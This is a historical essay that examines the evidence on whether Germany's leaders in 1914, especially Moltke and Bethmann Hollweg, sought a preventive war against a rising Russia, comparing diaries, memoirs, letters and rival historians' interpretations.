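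Thomas Otte, a diplomatic historian in the same discussion, objects that Bethmann Hollweg dismissed the meeting as the Kaiser "playing war again", that Germany made no systematic preparations for war afterwards, and that it did not coordinate its plans with Austria-Hungary. Röhl replies that more went on than people generally know. His example is Bethmann Hollweg's deputy, who complained that he had his hands full preparing for a possible mobilisation. But the deputy said this in November 1912, before the meeting, so his complaint supports Röhl's account of that month's crisis and is not evidence of a plan made in December. Röhl also goes further than his own correction allows when he says that the same leaders carried out a "carefully-laid" plan in the summer of 1914.

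Röhl's chapter on the subject, *Dress rehearsal in December*, opens with the remark that few documents on imperial Germany have caused historians so much "racking of brains". The entry is less puzzling when read only for what it shows about Moltke. He wanted war soon, said so to Wilhelm, and lost the argument to an admiral. But he could be more careful than he sounded that Sunday, and in February 1913 he wrote to Conrad advising him to wait.

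### Moltke in the spring of 1914

On 12 May 1914 Moltke met Conrad at Karlsbad in Bohemia. According to an account that Röhl quotes without saying who wrote it, the two men agreed that the situation was still favourable, and that when a suitable occasion came they should act vigorously and "if necessary" begin the war. They also agreed that nobody could yet win the civilian statesmen over to this.

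Conrad described the same meeting in memoirs published in Vienna between 1921 and 1925. He had asked Moltke what he would do if the campaign in the west failed while the Russians were attacking in the east. Moltke shrugged and said he would do what he could, since "We do not have superiority over the French." He also complained that people in Berlin still expected Britain to declare that it would stay out, which he thought it would never do. Conrad had done a great deal to bring about the war his side lost, so he had reason to show that Moltke had been just as willing to fight. But that motive does not explain why he would invent the shrug or the doubts about the French, since those details make both the alliance and Conrad look badly prepared.

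About a week later, Moltke talked to the foreign minister, Jagow. The Landeszentrale für politische Bildung Thüringen, a public agency for civic education, dates the conversation to 20 May and places it in a car on the way back to Berlin from a reception that Wilhelm had given at Potsdam. Moltke said that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies, but that in two or three years they would be so strong that he did not know how he would cope. He saw "no alternative to waging a preventive war" while Germany could still more or less pass the test, according to the translation in Mental Floss, a popular magazine. According to Rauchensteiner, he urged Jagow to take any opportunity to start one. Jagow disagreed because he thought that Germany's industry and population were growing so fast that it would do better to wait.

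This account of the conversation comes from Jagow, who later had good reason to remember Moltke pressing for war and himself refusing. He may therefore have made his own answer sound better than it was. Moltke's side is easier to believe because it agrees with what Müller recorded in 1912.

The third witness is Hermann von Eckardstein, a former diplomat. In his post-war memoirs he reported that on 1 June 1914 Moltke wished that matters would finally come to a head, because Germany was ready, and the sooner the better. This is the weakest evidence of the three, because Eckardstein was a critic of the government's foreign policy and no one else confirms the remark. But Müller's diary was unpublished when Eckardstein's memoirs came out, so he cannot have borrowed the phrase "the sooner the better" from there.

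Moltke also demanded from Wilhelm, almost as an ultimatum, that the army train every German fit to serve. The War Ministry rejected another increase in the army because of the cost. In a publication with colleagues, Levy calls this the last straw that convinced Moltke that war was the only option. If Levy is right, Moltke's demand for war arose partly from his failure to get more troops, and a government willing to pay for a larger army might have weakened that demand.

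Moltke thought only that a later war would be worse, but other officers saw a good chance of victory in 1914. His deputy, Georg von Waldersee, wrote in May that Germany had no reason to avoid a war. Lambi, in *Epilogue*, finds that the General Staff and the War Ministry both seemed to regard the moment as opportune, and not only because Russia was growing. They believed that the Russian army lacked confidence, that the French army had poor morale and weak training while it was changing to three years' service, and that the German infantry rifle and howitzers were better than the enemy's.

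### The last days of July

Moltke's best-sourced statement is a memorandum he wrote to Bethmann Hollweg, which survives in the government's files. It is dated 29 July 1914, though Trachtenberg says Moltke wrote it the day before. In the memorandum, which a modern collection titles *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, Moltke worked through the consequences of an Austro-Hungarian invasion of Serbia. Austria-Hungary had mobilised eight army corps against Serbia, and Russia was preparing twelve. Austria-Hungary would therefore have to mobilise the rest of its army to protect itself, and the alliances would then bring in Germany and France, while Russia claimed that Germany was attacking it. Unless a miracle happened at the last minute, the resulting war would destroy "for decades to come, almost all of European civilization".

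Moltke ended by asking the government to find out as soon as possible whether Russia and France were ready to risk war, because Germany's military position was getting worse every day. He did not mention 1917 or the Great Programme. He feared that the preparations Russia and France were making that week would weaken Germany's position within days. His argument had therefore moved towards preemption even before Russia ordered general mobilisation. He may still have had 1917 in mind, but he was writing to a chancellor who had not accepted the case for a preventive war, and the news from Russia gave him a better argument.

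Moltke's mood in these days was hard to read. On the night of 30 July he told his adjutant, Major von Haeften, that this would become a world war, that Britain would join it, and that nobody knew how it would end. Haeften published the remark in 1917. The military historian Stig Förster later found a fuller version among Haeften's papers, in which Moltke burst into tears as he spoke. Yet on 1 August, when German leaders briefly believed they might have to fight only Russia, Moltke was distraught and complained that all they needed now was for Russia to back out too.

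General Karl von Wenninger, the Bavarian army's representative in Berlin, recorded a very different mood in his diary. When news of the Russian general mobilisation arrived on 31 July, he hurried to the Prussian War Ministry, where he saw "beaming faces everywhere" and officers shaking hands in the corridors, congratulating each other on having "cleared the ditch". When one man asked whether it was really necessary to fight France as well, a general answered that it would be a pity not to. Müller, who had been so disappointed in 1912, also noted a brilliant mood at the outbreak of war, and credited the government with making Germany look like the victim of an attack.

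Röhl uses Wenninger's diary to argue that everyone who mattered in Berlin was relieved and had been waiting for a pretext. Trachtenberg complains that Fischer's school quotes these passages and leaves out the gloomier evidence, including Moltke's memorandum and tears. Wenninger was probably telling the truth about what he saw, but he was describing officers in the War Ministry after the decisive news had come. Their pleasure on 31 July cannot prove what anyone had intended at the beginning of the month. Their cheerfulness is also easy to explain. According to Stein, many in the War Ministry believed that a modern war had to be short, because the side that lost the opening battles would give up to save its economy.

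### A long war, and soon

Förster, building on work by the historian Lothar Burchardt, showed that Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, did not believe the Schlieffen Plan was certain to succeed. Fischer had supposed that the German army thought it an "infallible recipe for victory". In 1905, before he took up the post, Moltke predicted that a war against France alone would be a "long and tedious struggle". He expected France to fight on until Germany had broken the strength of the whole French people, and he thought the Germans would be exhausted even if they won. Studies inside the General Staff concluded that the plan's aim of surrounding and destroying the French army was "absolutely unachievable".

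Trachtenberg accepts the main finding but points out that Förster overstates what his predecessor, Burchardt, had claimed. Burchardt had said that some important generals, above all Moltke, the army's most senior planner, were thinking of a war of perhaps two years. He had not said that few German generals believed in a short war. The army was divided on how long a war would last.

Förster considers the resulting policy close to absurd. Generals who expected a long war neither prepared for one years in advance nor tried to keep Germany out of war altogether. Moltke is less to blame for the lack of preparation than this suggests, because he tried to build up long-term stocks and the War Ministry stopped him. Some of the irrationality arose because one office planned the war and another paid for it, with only an overworked emperor to coordinate them.

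Moltke could be pessimistic and still want to fight soon, because he was comparing a war now with a war later. This reasoning depends heavily on believing that war is inevitable, as a simple calculation shows. Let *p* be the chance of winning now, *q* the smaller chance of winning in three years, and *w* the probability that war comes anyway if Germany waits. Count a victory as 1, a defeat as 0 and lasting peace as *v*. Fighting now is worth *p*, and waiting is worth *wq* + (1 − *w*)*v*. If war is certain, *w* is 1 and the value of peace drops out, so fighting now is better whenever *p* is greater than *q*, even if both are small.

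Suppose instead that Germany has a 50 per cent chance of winning now and 30 per cent later, and that peace is worth 0.9 of a victory. Fighting now is then the better choice only if the chance of a later war is above two thirds. If peace is worth more than victory, say 1.2, because even the winner would be ruined, the chance of a later war has to be nearly 80 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody in Berlin made such a calculation, but they show that the worse Moltke thought the war would be, the surer he needed to be that it was coming. Moltke did believe it was coming, and said so in 1912, but his evidence for this was much poorer than his evidence about Russian railways. Jagow had disputed the other half of the argument, that Germany's chances were falling.

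A less generous explanation is that Moltke may have wanted a war for other reasons, as many professional soldiers did, and used the Russian figures to justify it. He called for war before the Great Programme existed, which fits this explanation but fits just as well with the view that he saw Germany's position getting worse from about 1910. The sources that might settle the question are probably the ones his family burned.

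### From the generals to the government

Enough independent witnesses reported the generals' statements, over a long enough time, to establish that the head of the German army wanted an early war and that fear of Russia's growth was his main argument. In May 1914 he did not believe he had persuaded the government. He and Conrad said so at Karlsbad, and Jagow's answer a week later confirmed that he had not.

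Historians disagree about whether Moltke's advice affected German policy in July. Hew Strachan holds that his ideas about preventive war played no part in the crisis, and Otte argues that Bethmann Hollweg did not consider a preventive war and was trying to confine the fighting to Serbia. Trachtenberg thinks there is no serious doubt that preventive thinking influenced German policy. Röhl emphasizes an instruction of 16 June 1914, in which Waldersee asked the military representatives of Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg to stop sending written reports home because General Staff officers would brief their war ministries in person. The instruction shows that the General Staff wanted to keep something off paper twelve days before Sarajevo. Röhl admits that he does not know what it was, and no evidence supports his suggestion that German officers may have known about the assassins.

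The army could influence the decision without persuading anyone to start a war. Bethmann Hollweg's government had approved the General Staff's plan of operations, which meant accepting that the army's timetable would determine what Germany did once Russia mobilised. The government also relied on the army to estimate Germany's chances. A chancellor who hoped for a local war, and who had heard from Moltke, his chief of staff, that Germany could still win a general war in 1914 but not in 1917, had less reason to fear that the war would spread. Moltke's advice could have had this effect only if the civilians believed his forecast, and his own words cannot show whether they did.

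## What the civilian leaders wrote in 1914 and admitted later

Moltke could urge war, but he could not promise Vienna German support. Wilhelm and Bethmann Hollweg made that promise, and Jagow's Foreign Office carried out the policy that followed. Any statements by these men that Russia would soon be too strong are therefore better evidence about the German decision than anything the generals said. Several survive, some from July 1914 and some from after Bethmann Hollweg left office.

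### Riezler's diary for the first week of July

Riezler was thirty-two, a classicist by training who had written two books on world politics. In the second, published under a pseudonym in 1914, he discussed bluffing as a method of diplomacy. He warned that a government that bluffed too far might be unable to back down, even when that was sensible, because of its own ambitions and nationalist anger. 1914-1918-online's *Riezler, Kurt* (2016) finds that the Chancellor's policy in July closely resembled this idea of bluff.

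After confirming the blank cheque on 6 July, Bethmann Hollweg returned to his country house at Hohenfinow, where he explained to Riezler, at night on the veranda, what he had done. Jarausch (2012) quotes Riezler's account at length in *The Illusion of Limited War*, first published in 1969.

The Chancellor had heard that Britain and Russia were negotiating a naval agreement and a landing in Pomerania, on Germany's Baltic coast, and he called this the last link in a chain. The British Admiralty publicly denied the reports. The Chancellor thought that Russia's military power was growing fast, and that Germany's position would be untenable once Russia had finished its strategic railways in Poland. He also thought that Austria-Hungary was becoming weaker and less mobile and could no longer go to war for a German interest, and that the Entente knew all this.

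He went on to say that an attack on Serbia could lead to a world war, which would overturn everything that existed, however it ended. But if Germany held Vienna back, the Austrians would say that Germany had abandoned them. They would turn to the Western powers, and Germany would lose its last important ally. The future belonged to Russia, "which grows and grows". If war came from the east, so that Germany was fighting for Austria-Hungary and not the reverse, Germany had a chance of winning. If war did not come, because the Tsar did not want it or because an alarmed France advised peace, Germany had a chance of splitting the Entente.

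Bethmann Hollweg had clearly accepted the General Staff's forecast. Its paper on Russia's growing power and another on the Russian railways had reached Arthur Zimmermann, the under-secretary at the Foreign Office, the day before he first met Hoyos, and Jarausch thinks that such studies had strengthened the Chancellor's fear of Russia. But Moltke concluded from the forecast that Germany should fight soon, whereas Bethmann Hollweg also considered what Germany might gain without a war.

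Historians date these remarks differently. The political scientist Dale Copeland, in Jervis and colleagues, dates the remarks on the railways, the world war and the growth of Russia to 6 July, and those on winning the war or splitting the Entente to 8 July. Trachtenberg cites the same printed edition but dates the remark about the overthrow of everything to 7 July. Jarausch dates the remarks on the railways to 7 July and all the rest to 8 July. Copeland may be using the date of the conversation, and the others the date of the entry. The difference matters little, because on any of these dates the Chancellor had already given his promise and was explaining his decision to a trusted assistant.

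Historians disagree more seriously about what Bethmann Hollweg wanted. Copeland believes that Germany alone among the great powers preferred a general war to peace, and that its leaders saw a local war only as a fallback. He calls the first entry a clear statement that Russia's growth made a general war critical. That goes beyond the entry itself, in which Riezler wrote that the situation was untenable and that action against Serbia *can* lead to world war. Copeland also relies on the word "still". In his translation, Germany would "still" have the prospect of splitting the Entente if war did not come, which he reads as the second-best outcome. Jarausch translates the line without "still" and introduces it as the better outcome. The German words, *doch noch*, could support Copeland's reading, but a worried man could also have used them to reassure himself that some good might come of it either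 way. They are a weak basis for ranking Bethmann Hollweg's preferences, particularly if Riezler revised the text later.

According to Jarausch, Bethmann Hollweg hoped for a local war and a diplomatic triumph, but thought a continental war against Russia and France about equally likely. He would accept a continental war because the General Staff promised a good chance of winning it, but he thought a world war against Britain as well was an unacceptable danger. This is the fullest version of the "calculated risk" interpretation, and it fits most of Riezler's diary. Its weak point is that the danger the Chancellor named to Riezler was a world war, the one outcome he supposedly could not accept. Jarausch answers that Bethmann Hollweg counted on Britain to help contain the conflict, as it had in 1913. On 23 July the Chancellor was still telling Wilhelm that Britain was unlikely to enter the fight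 immediately.

The later entries also count against Copeland. On 14 July Riezler wrote that the Chancellor called his policy a leap in the dark and "the most serious duty". On 20 July Bethmann Hollweg marvelled at Russia's growing demands and energy, doubted that Germany could hold it off much longer, and wondered how to break up the existing alliances. He thought that if the Western powers failed to back Russia fully over Serbia, Russia might see that it had to come to terms with Germany. He even preferred a lasting understanding with Russia to one with Britain, though it would be much harder to get. So he had two answers to Russia's growth, fighting Russia now or frightening it into changing sides, and he hoped that backing Vienna might achieve the second.

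### Did Riezler rewrite the July pages?

The diary became known gradually. Karl Dietrich Erdmann quoted from it in a 1964 article, and Riezler's daughter let Jarausch use the manuscript. Geiss (1972) reported in *Weltherrschaft durch Hegemonie* that Erdmann's edition came out in the summer of 1972, after years of discussion and announcements. Geiss, one of Fischer's main followers, thought it the most important publication since Fischer's first book on the war. Historians on both sides of the Fischer controversy used the diary. Rauchensteiner lists Fischer, Geiss and their opponents Erdmann and Egmont Zechlin among those who drew attention to Riezler's role.

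The original version of the July entries in Riezler's diary does not survive. In his encyclopedia article for 1914-1918-online, Bernd Sösemann concludes that Riezler later rewrote some of them, and he thinks Erdmann edited them badly. He therefore considers their authenticity open to dispute but still finds them valuable for understanding Bethmann Hollweg. Even Jarausch, who trusted the diary, noted that Riezler took no notes at the height of the crisis and summarised those days about two weeks later.

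The 1972 edition of Riezler's diary was the only one until 2008, when the same publisher reissued it with an introduction by Holger Afflerbach. Mombauer cites the diary among the documents whose meaning and authenticity historians have continued to debate. In 2014 Sösemann published a critical edition of the entries from 7 July to 15 August. In 2016 Guenther Roth and John Röhl published Riezler's wartime letters to his fiancée, Käthe Liebermann. The earliest letters that bear on this question date from August 1914, so they provide a check on the diary that no later revision of it could have affected.

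Suppose that Riezler did revise the July entries to protect the Chancellor's reputation. He would have had good reason to enlarge the fear of Russia, because it makes German policy look defensive. He would have had less reason to add that the Chancellor foresaw a world war and went ahead, or that he hoped to profit from the crisis by splitting the Entente. On this reasoning, the passages about Russia are the ones that most need outside support, and they have it:

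| Remark in the diary | Other evidence from 1914 |
|---|---|
| Russian railways will make Germany's position untenable | The two General Staff papers in the Foreign Office files, and Jagow's letter of 18 July |
| An alarmed France may advise peace and so split the Entente | Bethmann Hollweg's letter of 15 July to the governor of Alsace-Lorraine, which expresses the same hope |
| A general war would overturn everything that exists | His remark to the Bavarian envoy, reported on 4 June, that a preventive strike would topple several thrones |
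| An action against Serbia can lead to world war | Riezler's letter of 22 August, calling the war "calculated" |

The last item is the least direct. Riezler wrote to his fiancée that nobody in Berlin had wanted the war, but that the government had calculated on it and it had come at the best possible moment. He was describing a risk that the government accepted. He was also a young man writing in the third week of the war, when it seemed to be going well. In 1930 he wrote to the journalist Theodor Wolff that Germany had undoubtedly played a risky game out of fear, and had perhaps thought it less risky than it was because it underestimated Russia's willingness to fight. By then Germany had lost the war, but his account of the motive had hardly changed.

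### Jagow's letter to Lichnowsky

On 18 July, five days before the ultimatum, Jagow wrote privately to Prince Lichnowsky, the ambassador in London, who had criticised the policy of backing Austria-Hungary. The letter was published in a 1919 collection of German documents, and nobody suspects that Jagow revised it. He wrote that Russia was not ready to strike yet but would be ready to fight in a few years, and that the feeling of the "Slavic element" in Russia was growing more hostile to Germany. He expected Russia to want to avoid war for the time being, so he still hoped and believed that the conflict could be localised. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but that if the fight came, Germany must not shrink from it.

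Fischer thought this letter summed up the German attitude "in a nutshell". In his paraphrase, Jagow wrote that the struggle between Teuton and Slav was bound to come and that the present was therefore the best moment for Germany. Trachtenberg compared the paraphrase with the original, and reports in Jervis and colleagues that Jagow mentioned no such struggle. Jagow had argued that war with Russia was avoidable because Russia was still weak, and Fischer had turned this into an argument for provoking war while it was weak. Trachtenberg is right, and quoting Jagow's own rejection of preventive war would have strengthened his case.

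Even so, the letter connects Russia's growth with the timing of German policy. If Russia was too weak to intervene in 1914 but would be strong enough by 1917, Austria-Hungary had only a few years in which it could attack Serbia without bringing in Russia. Even if Jagow wanted only a local war, he therefore had a reason to act quickly. The forecast also gave him less reason to fear being wrong, because if Russia did fight, it would be fighting before it was ready.

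By his own later account, Jagow told Moltke in May that time was on Germany's side. In July he wrote to Lichnowsky that Russia would be stronger later. Perhaps he changed his mind after the murders in Sarajevo, or perhaps he later improved his account of what he had told Moltke. He was also trying to persuade a sceptical colleague, and Russia's present weakness was the most reassuring thing he could tell him. The letter is good evidence of the argument the Foreign Office found convincing, but the government's actions are a better guide to whether it sincerely wanted localisation.

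### The Kaiser's "now or never"

Wilhelm wrote "now or never" in his angry notes on a cautious report that Heinrich von Tschirschky, his ambassador in Vienna, sent on 30 June. According to Trachtenberg, Wilhelm was referring only to a reckoning with Serbia, but Fischer presented the words as a comment on a general European war. The phrase is one of the most quoted of the crisis, and out of context it sounds like a summary of the case for preventive war.

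Wilhelm's later reactions support Trachtenberg. When he read Serbia's conciliatory reply at the end of July, he thought the reason for war had gone. If "now or never" had meant fighting Russia before 1917, Serbia's reply would have made no difference, because Russia would still have been building its railways. On 30 July, in a long note on a dispatch from St Petersburg, he wrote that a net had suddenly fallen over Germany's head. He put most of the blame on Britain, which he accused of using Germany's loyalty to Austria-Hungary to destroy Germany, and he did not welcome the war as one Germany needed.

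In an account published after the war, Bethmann Hollweg recalled Wilhelm telling him on 5 July that Germany must do everything it could to keep the quarrel from becoming an international conflict, and that Germany's own vital interests required the preservation of Austria-Hungary. By then the Chancellor had a strong motive to remember the conversation that way, but Wilhelm's marginal note, which he wrote for officials rather than later readers, does not contradict the account.

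In the same exchange, Copeland still describes German leaders as having a "now or never" frame of mind in which general war seemed better than continued peace. That may be true of Moltke, but in Wilhelm's case the phrase shows only that he wanted Vienna to attack Serbia at once. His ally had told him that a war with Serbia might involve Russia, and he was prepared to accept that.

### Bethmann Hollweg's warnings and admissions

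Before the crisis, Bethmann Hollweg spoke against preventive war several times. In March 1912, when he offered his resignation, which Wilhelm refused, he wrote that Germany would fight if others forced war upon it. He added that bringing on a war when neither Germany's honour nor its vital interests were in danger would be a sin against its destiny, even if victory were certain. In April 1913 he told the German parliament that nobody could imagine the misery and destruction of a world war, and that it would probably make all earlier wars look like a childish game.

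Early in June 1914, three weeks before the Sarajevo assassination, Bethmann Hollweg told the Bavarian envoy, Count Hugo von Lerchenfeld, that Germany's diplomatic situation was bad and that Russia was becoming more dangerous, but he rejected a preventive strike. Some conservatives hoped that a war would strengthen the old order at home, but he thought it would greatly increase the power of the Social Democrats, who were preaching peace. Within about five weeks he had given Vienna its blank cheque, while repeating to Riezler that a great war would overturn everything.

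The exception Bethmann Hollweg had made in 1912 explains part of the change. He had ruled out a war of choice unless Germany's honour or vital interests were at stake, and in July he decided that the survival of Austria-Hungary was such an interest. Jarausch believes that he thought he was keeping to the principle in his old letter. On 30 July he told the Prussian ministers that all the governments and most of the peoples were peaceable, but that control had been lost and the stone had started rolling. In saying this he avoided blaming anyone, himself included, though his words also fit a man whose gamble was failing.

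Bethmann Hollweg was franker after he left office in 1917. Conrad Haussmann, a Liberal politician, visited him at Hohenfinow and recorded their conversation in a note dated 24 February 1918. (Sösemann's encyclopedia article gives 1919, but the date on the note is more reliable.) "Lord yes, in a certain sense it was a preventive war," Bethmann Hollweg said. He gave as reasons the constant threat of attack, the growing likelihood that war would become inevitable, and the military's claim that Germany could still fight without being defeated but would not be able to in two years. "Yes, the generals," he added. He thought that only an understanding with Britain could have prevented the war, and that Germany could not desert Austria-Hungary in such danger after deciding on a common policy with it.

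In June 1919 he wrote to Jagow that "it borders on a preventive war". In the same letter he called it absolutely false that Germany had encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia. The same year he told the historian Friedrich Thimme, who later edited the German diplomatic documents, that in 1914 the military had been convinced that Germany could still win a war but would not be able to in a few years. He added that this had of course affected how the government dealt with the Serbian question.

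Bethmann Hollweg made all three admissions in private, and they carry some weight because they went against his interest and Germany's. In February 1918 Germany was still telling its people that they were fighting a war of defence, and in June 1919 it was about to sign a peace treaty that blamed the war on German aggression. But the admissions also let him share the blame with the generals, which he plainly wanted to do. His denial in the letter to Jagow is also hard to reconcile with a report of 6 July 1914 from the Austro-Hungarian ambassador, Count László Szögyény, that the Chancellor considered immediate action against Serbia the best solution. Szögyény may have exaggerated to help the war party in Vienna. Still, Bethmann Hollweg seems to have misremembered, or hidden, how much he encouraged Vienna, while admitting why he had been willing to take the risk.

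His admissions were also limited. He told Thimme that the soldiers' forecast had affected policy towards Serbia, and told Haussmann that the war was preventive "in a certain sense". Neither statement means that he had wanted a general war in July. They are strong evidence for the second of the three claims about German motives, that the belief in Russia's rise made German leaders accept the risk of general war, but they do not support the third.

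### Strachan, Otte and the documents

Strachan, in a 2007 essay on preemption and prevention, and Otte, in his 2014 history of the crisis, nevertheless deny that the Chancellor thought in preventive terms at all. Otte writes that the Chancellor had "given no thought to a preventive war", one of the judgements that Trachtenberg disputes in Jervis and colleagues.

Otte's reason is that the civilian leaders believed the conflict could be localised, and several documents support him. The Chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, had rejected a preventive strike in June. On 5 July Erich von Falkenhayn, the War Minister, wrote to Moltke that Bethmann Hollweg seemed to doubt, as he himself did, that Vienna was serious about its stronger language, so the Chancellor can hardly have thought he was starting a European war that afternoon. The next day, when Zimmermann drafted an instruction promising Austria-Hungary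 support "in all circumstances", the Chancellor struck out those words. On 9 July his deputy, Clemens von Delbrück, told him that the planned ultimatum meant war. He replied that any serious consequences could be confined to Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Delbrück published this account in his memoirs ten years later, but Jagow's letter from July 1914 expresses the same belief.

The denial is therefore sound if it means only that Bethmann Hollweg did not set out in early July to start a war with Russia, but Otte's wording goes further. To maintain that the Chancellor gave no thought to a preventive war, a historian would have to reject the July pages of the diary and what he told Haussmann, Jagow and Thimme. Each of these can be challenged separately. Riezler may have altered the diary, and Bethmann Hollweg may have wanted to blame the generals. But Riezler's motives for rewriting cannot explain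 a note by Haussmann, and Bethmann Hollweg's later wish to blame the generals cannot explain a letter that Jagow wrote in July 1914. Szögyény also reported in his telegram that Bethmann Hollweg considered the present moment more favourable than a later one. That was advice about Serbia, but it shows that he was already comparing now with later on the day he confirmed the blank cheque.

Some of the disagreement is about the meaning of "preventive". Copeland insists that the word describes only a war that a government deliberately chooses over peace. By that definition, Strachan and Otte have a good case, and Copeland has to show that Bethmann Hollweg chose such a war. If the word also covers a government that runs a greater risk of war because it would rather fight now than later, then Bethmann Hollweg knowingly thought in preventive terms. He seems to have had this looser meaning in mind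 when he said "in a certain sense".

None of this shows that fear of Russia was his main motive, which Levy's definition of a preventive war requires. Whenever he explained himself at any length, he also mentioned the danger of losing Austria-Hungary. The two fears were hard to separate, because without Austria-Hungary Germany would have had to face a stronger Russia alone. But a chancellor who expected no change in Russian power would still have worried about losing his last important ally. He had restrained Austria-Hungary less than two years earlier, and he explained why he was now encouraging it by telling Riezler that the position was worse than in 1912, because this time Austria-Hungary was on the defensive against Serbian and Russian intrigues.

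## German decisions in the Balkan crisis of 1912 to 1913 and in July 1914

Historians can test the Chancellor's explanation for his change of policy against what Germany did in the two crises. Unlike diaries and memoirs, these actions could not be rewritten after the war. But a German decision helps to show what Berlin wanted only if a government with other aims would have decided differently.

Copeland argues in Jervis and colleagues that Germany alone wanted a general war. He thinks any account of the war must explain why Berlin restrained Vienna in the winter of 1912–13 but pushed it in July 1914. It must also explain why Germany surprised Russia with a declaration of war on 1 August, when a settlement still seemed possible and the German army did not expect to fight Russia for weeks.

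### Restraint in the Balkan wars

Germany backed Austria-Hungary at the start of the Balkan crisis. On 28 November 1912 Bethmann Hollweg told a committee of the Bundesrat, the council of the German states, that if Austria-Hungary had to fight for its position as a great power, Germany must stand by it whatever the cause. Otherwise, he said, Germany would have to fight later beside a weakened Austria-Hungary. He was already comparing a war now with a war later, but the change he feared was his ally's decline.

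Ten days later, Haldane's warning that Britain was unlikely to stay out reached Wilhelm. Röhl argues in *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014) that this threat deterred Berlin at the last minute. On 11 December Germany withdrew its support, and Austria-Hungary gave up the idea of attacking Serbia.

The danger lasted through the winter, because Austria-Hungary and Russia both kept mobilised troops on their common border until March. In January 1913 Berchtold secretly sent the diplomat Friedrich von Szápáry to Berlin to learn Germany's position, and the Germans told him that they had no desire for war. Bethmann Hollweg and Moltke repeated the message in letters of 10 February. Bethmann Hollweg wrote to Berchtold that Russia could hardly stand by while Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, because it would lose immense prestige. He added that using force just when there was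 a prospect, if only a distant one, of settling the conflict "in conditions essentially more favorable to us" would be an error of incalculable magnitude. Moltke wrote to Conrad that a European war between "Germanism and Slavism" had to come sooner or later, but that the Slavs must be the aggressors. Moran adds that Moltke thought it would be hard, as things stood, to find an effective slogan for a major war.

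The crisis ended in mid-March without a war. That summer, when Vienna was again thinking of intervening against Serbia, the Chancellor advised Berchtold to let the Balkan states fight among themselves. He warned that an Austro-Hungarian attack would mean a European war, and said he expected Vienna to inform him before deciding to attack.

### What changed between the two crises

Copeland argues that Germany held back in 1912 because it was not ready for war. It still had to enlarge its army and finish the naval canal, and by July 1914 it had made enough progress on both. Moltke's letter fits this explanation, since he told Conrad to wait until Russia could be blamed for a war, without telling him to give up the idea.

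Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg's letter to Berchtold fits Copeland's argument less well. Copeland assumes that "more favorable" conditions meant better conditions for a war, but Bethmann Hollweg may have been thinking of Britain. In letters to a friend that Jarausch quotes, he wrote in December 1911 that an understanding with Britain was Germany's most urgent task, and in March 1913, six weeks after writing to Berchtold, that Germany must keep France in check through a cautious policy towards Russia and Britain. If he hoped to draw Britain away from the Entente, he had a good reason to avoid a Balkan war, whether or not he wanted a war later.

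The delay is also hard to explain by fear of Russia alone. If Berlin had thought only about Russia's growth, it should have preferred to fight in 1912, as Moltke told Wilhelm at the time. Something else must have outweighed that fear in 1912 but no longer did by July 1914. Copeland's explanation is that Germany was not ready in 1912. Moran points to the murder of Franz Ferdinand, which gave Germany the popular cause that Moltke had said it lacked. Röhl's explanation is the British threat, but he finds it a great mystery that the men it deterred in December 1912 could believe a year and a half later that Britain would stand aside. Bethmann Hollweg was if anything more worried about Britain in July 1914, because he had heard of its naval talks with Russia.

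Private letters written at the time support the Chancellor's own explanation, which is Austria-Hungary's decline. On 7 April 1914 he wrote to the same friend that Vienna could not get along with Serbia, and that in a real conflict it would face Russia, the entire Balkans and possibly Turkey. He added that Germany must not let such a fate overwhelm it, but that resisting it was hard. Jagow wrote on 6 July that the Habsburg empire was dissolving more and more and losing prestige at home and abroad. In the April letter the Chancellor also worried that Vienna might again pursue a policy of prestige without the means to back it up, making the situation very serious. This worry suggests that he was not waiting for Vienna to give him an occasion for war.

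By 1914 Russia was stronger and Austria-Hungary weaker than in 1912, so we cannot determine from comparing the two crises how much each change contributed to the shift in German policy. But until the summer of 1914, German civilian leaders repeatedly passed up a war that Moltke said would only become harder to win.

### Three accounts of what Germany preferred

Copeland bases his case against Trachtenberg on how German leaders ranked the possible outcomes, a method he takes from a 1990–91 article by Levy. He considers five outcomes: the existing peace, a negotiated settlement, a local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, a continental war with Austria-Hungary on Germany's side, and a continental war without Austria-Hungary. For simplicity, he leaves out whether Britain would fight.

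According to Copeland, Germany most wanted a continental war with Austria-Hungary's support, then a local war, then a negotiated settlement, then the existing peace, and least of all a continental war without Austria-Hungary. He also summarises Trachtenberg's view as a ranking, though Trachtenberg drew up none himself. In that ranking, Germany most wanted a local war, then a negotiated settlement, then the existing peace, and preferred all three to a continental war, even with Austria-Hungary's support.

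Copeland describes the difference with two terms from game theory. In "chicken", two drivers race towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve but would rather swerve than crash. In Trachtenberg's account, Germany was like such a driver and raised the risk of war to win a concession. In "deadlock", a state prefers fighting to any settlement it could get. Copeland thinks Germany was in this position from late June 1914.

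Jarausch describes a calculated risk, a kind of "defensive aggressiveness", in which a local war was the preferred outcome, as it is in Trachtenberg's view. He also includes a war in which Britain joined Germany's enemies, an outcome Copeland leaves out, and says it was the one the Chancellor could not accept.

Fear of a rising rival can lead a government to run a high risk of a continental war that it would not choose over peace. If a government values a successful local war at 1, a continental war at 0, and the existing peace at *s*, somewhere in between, and *p* is the chance that the local war spreads, then backing Vienna is worth 1 − *p* and restraining it is worth *s*. Backing Vienna is the better choice when *p* is less than 1 − *s*. A chancellor who values peace at 0.6 will accept a risk of up to 40 per cent. If he comes to believe that Russia will soon be able to dictate to Germany,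 he may value peace at only 0.3 and accept a risk of up to 70 per cent. Jarausch thinks that Bethmann Hollweg considered a continental war about as likely as a local one. On these invented figures, Bethmann Hollweg would have restrained Vienna before he became so afraid of Russia and backed it afterwards, although he thought a continental war the worst outcome throughout.

In Copeland's account, Germany preferred both a local and a continental war to the existing peace. It therefore gained from backing Vienna whatever Russia did, and the size of the risk that Russia would intervene hardly mattered.

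The three readings make these predictions about German conduct:

| German move | Preferred a continental war (Copeland) | Preferred a local war (Trachtenberg) | Calculated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain Vienna in 1912–13 | Yes, until Germany is ready | Yes, while the stakes do not justify the danger | Yes, while Britain seems likely to fight |
| Back Vienna in July 1914 and urge speed | Yes, before Vienna loses its nerve | Yes, before Russia can react | Yes, before Russia can react |
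| Obstruct mediation | Yes, to the end | Yes, while Russia seems to be bluffing | Yes, while Britain seems likely to stay out |
| Press Vienna to accept a settlement on 30 July | No, or only for show | Yes, because Russia is not bluffing | Yes, because Britain may fight |
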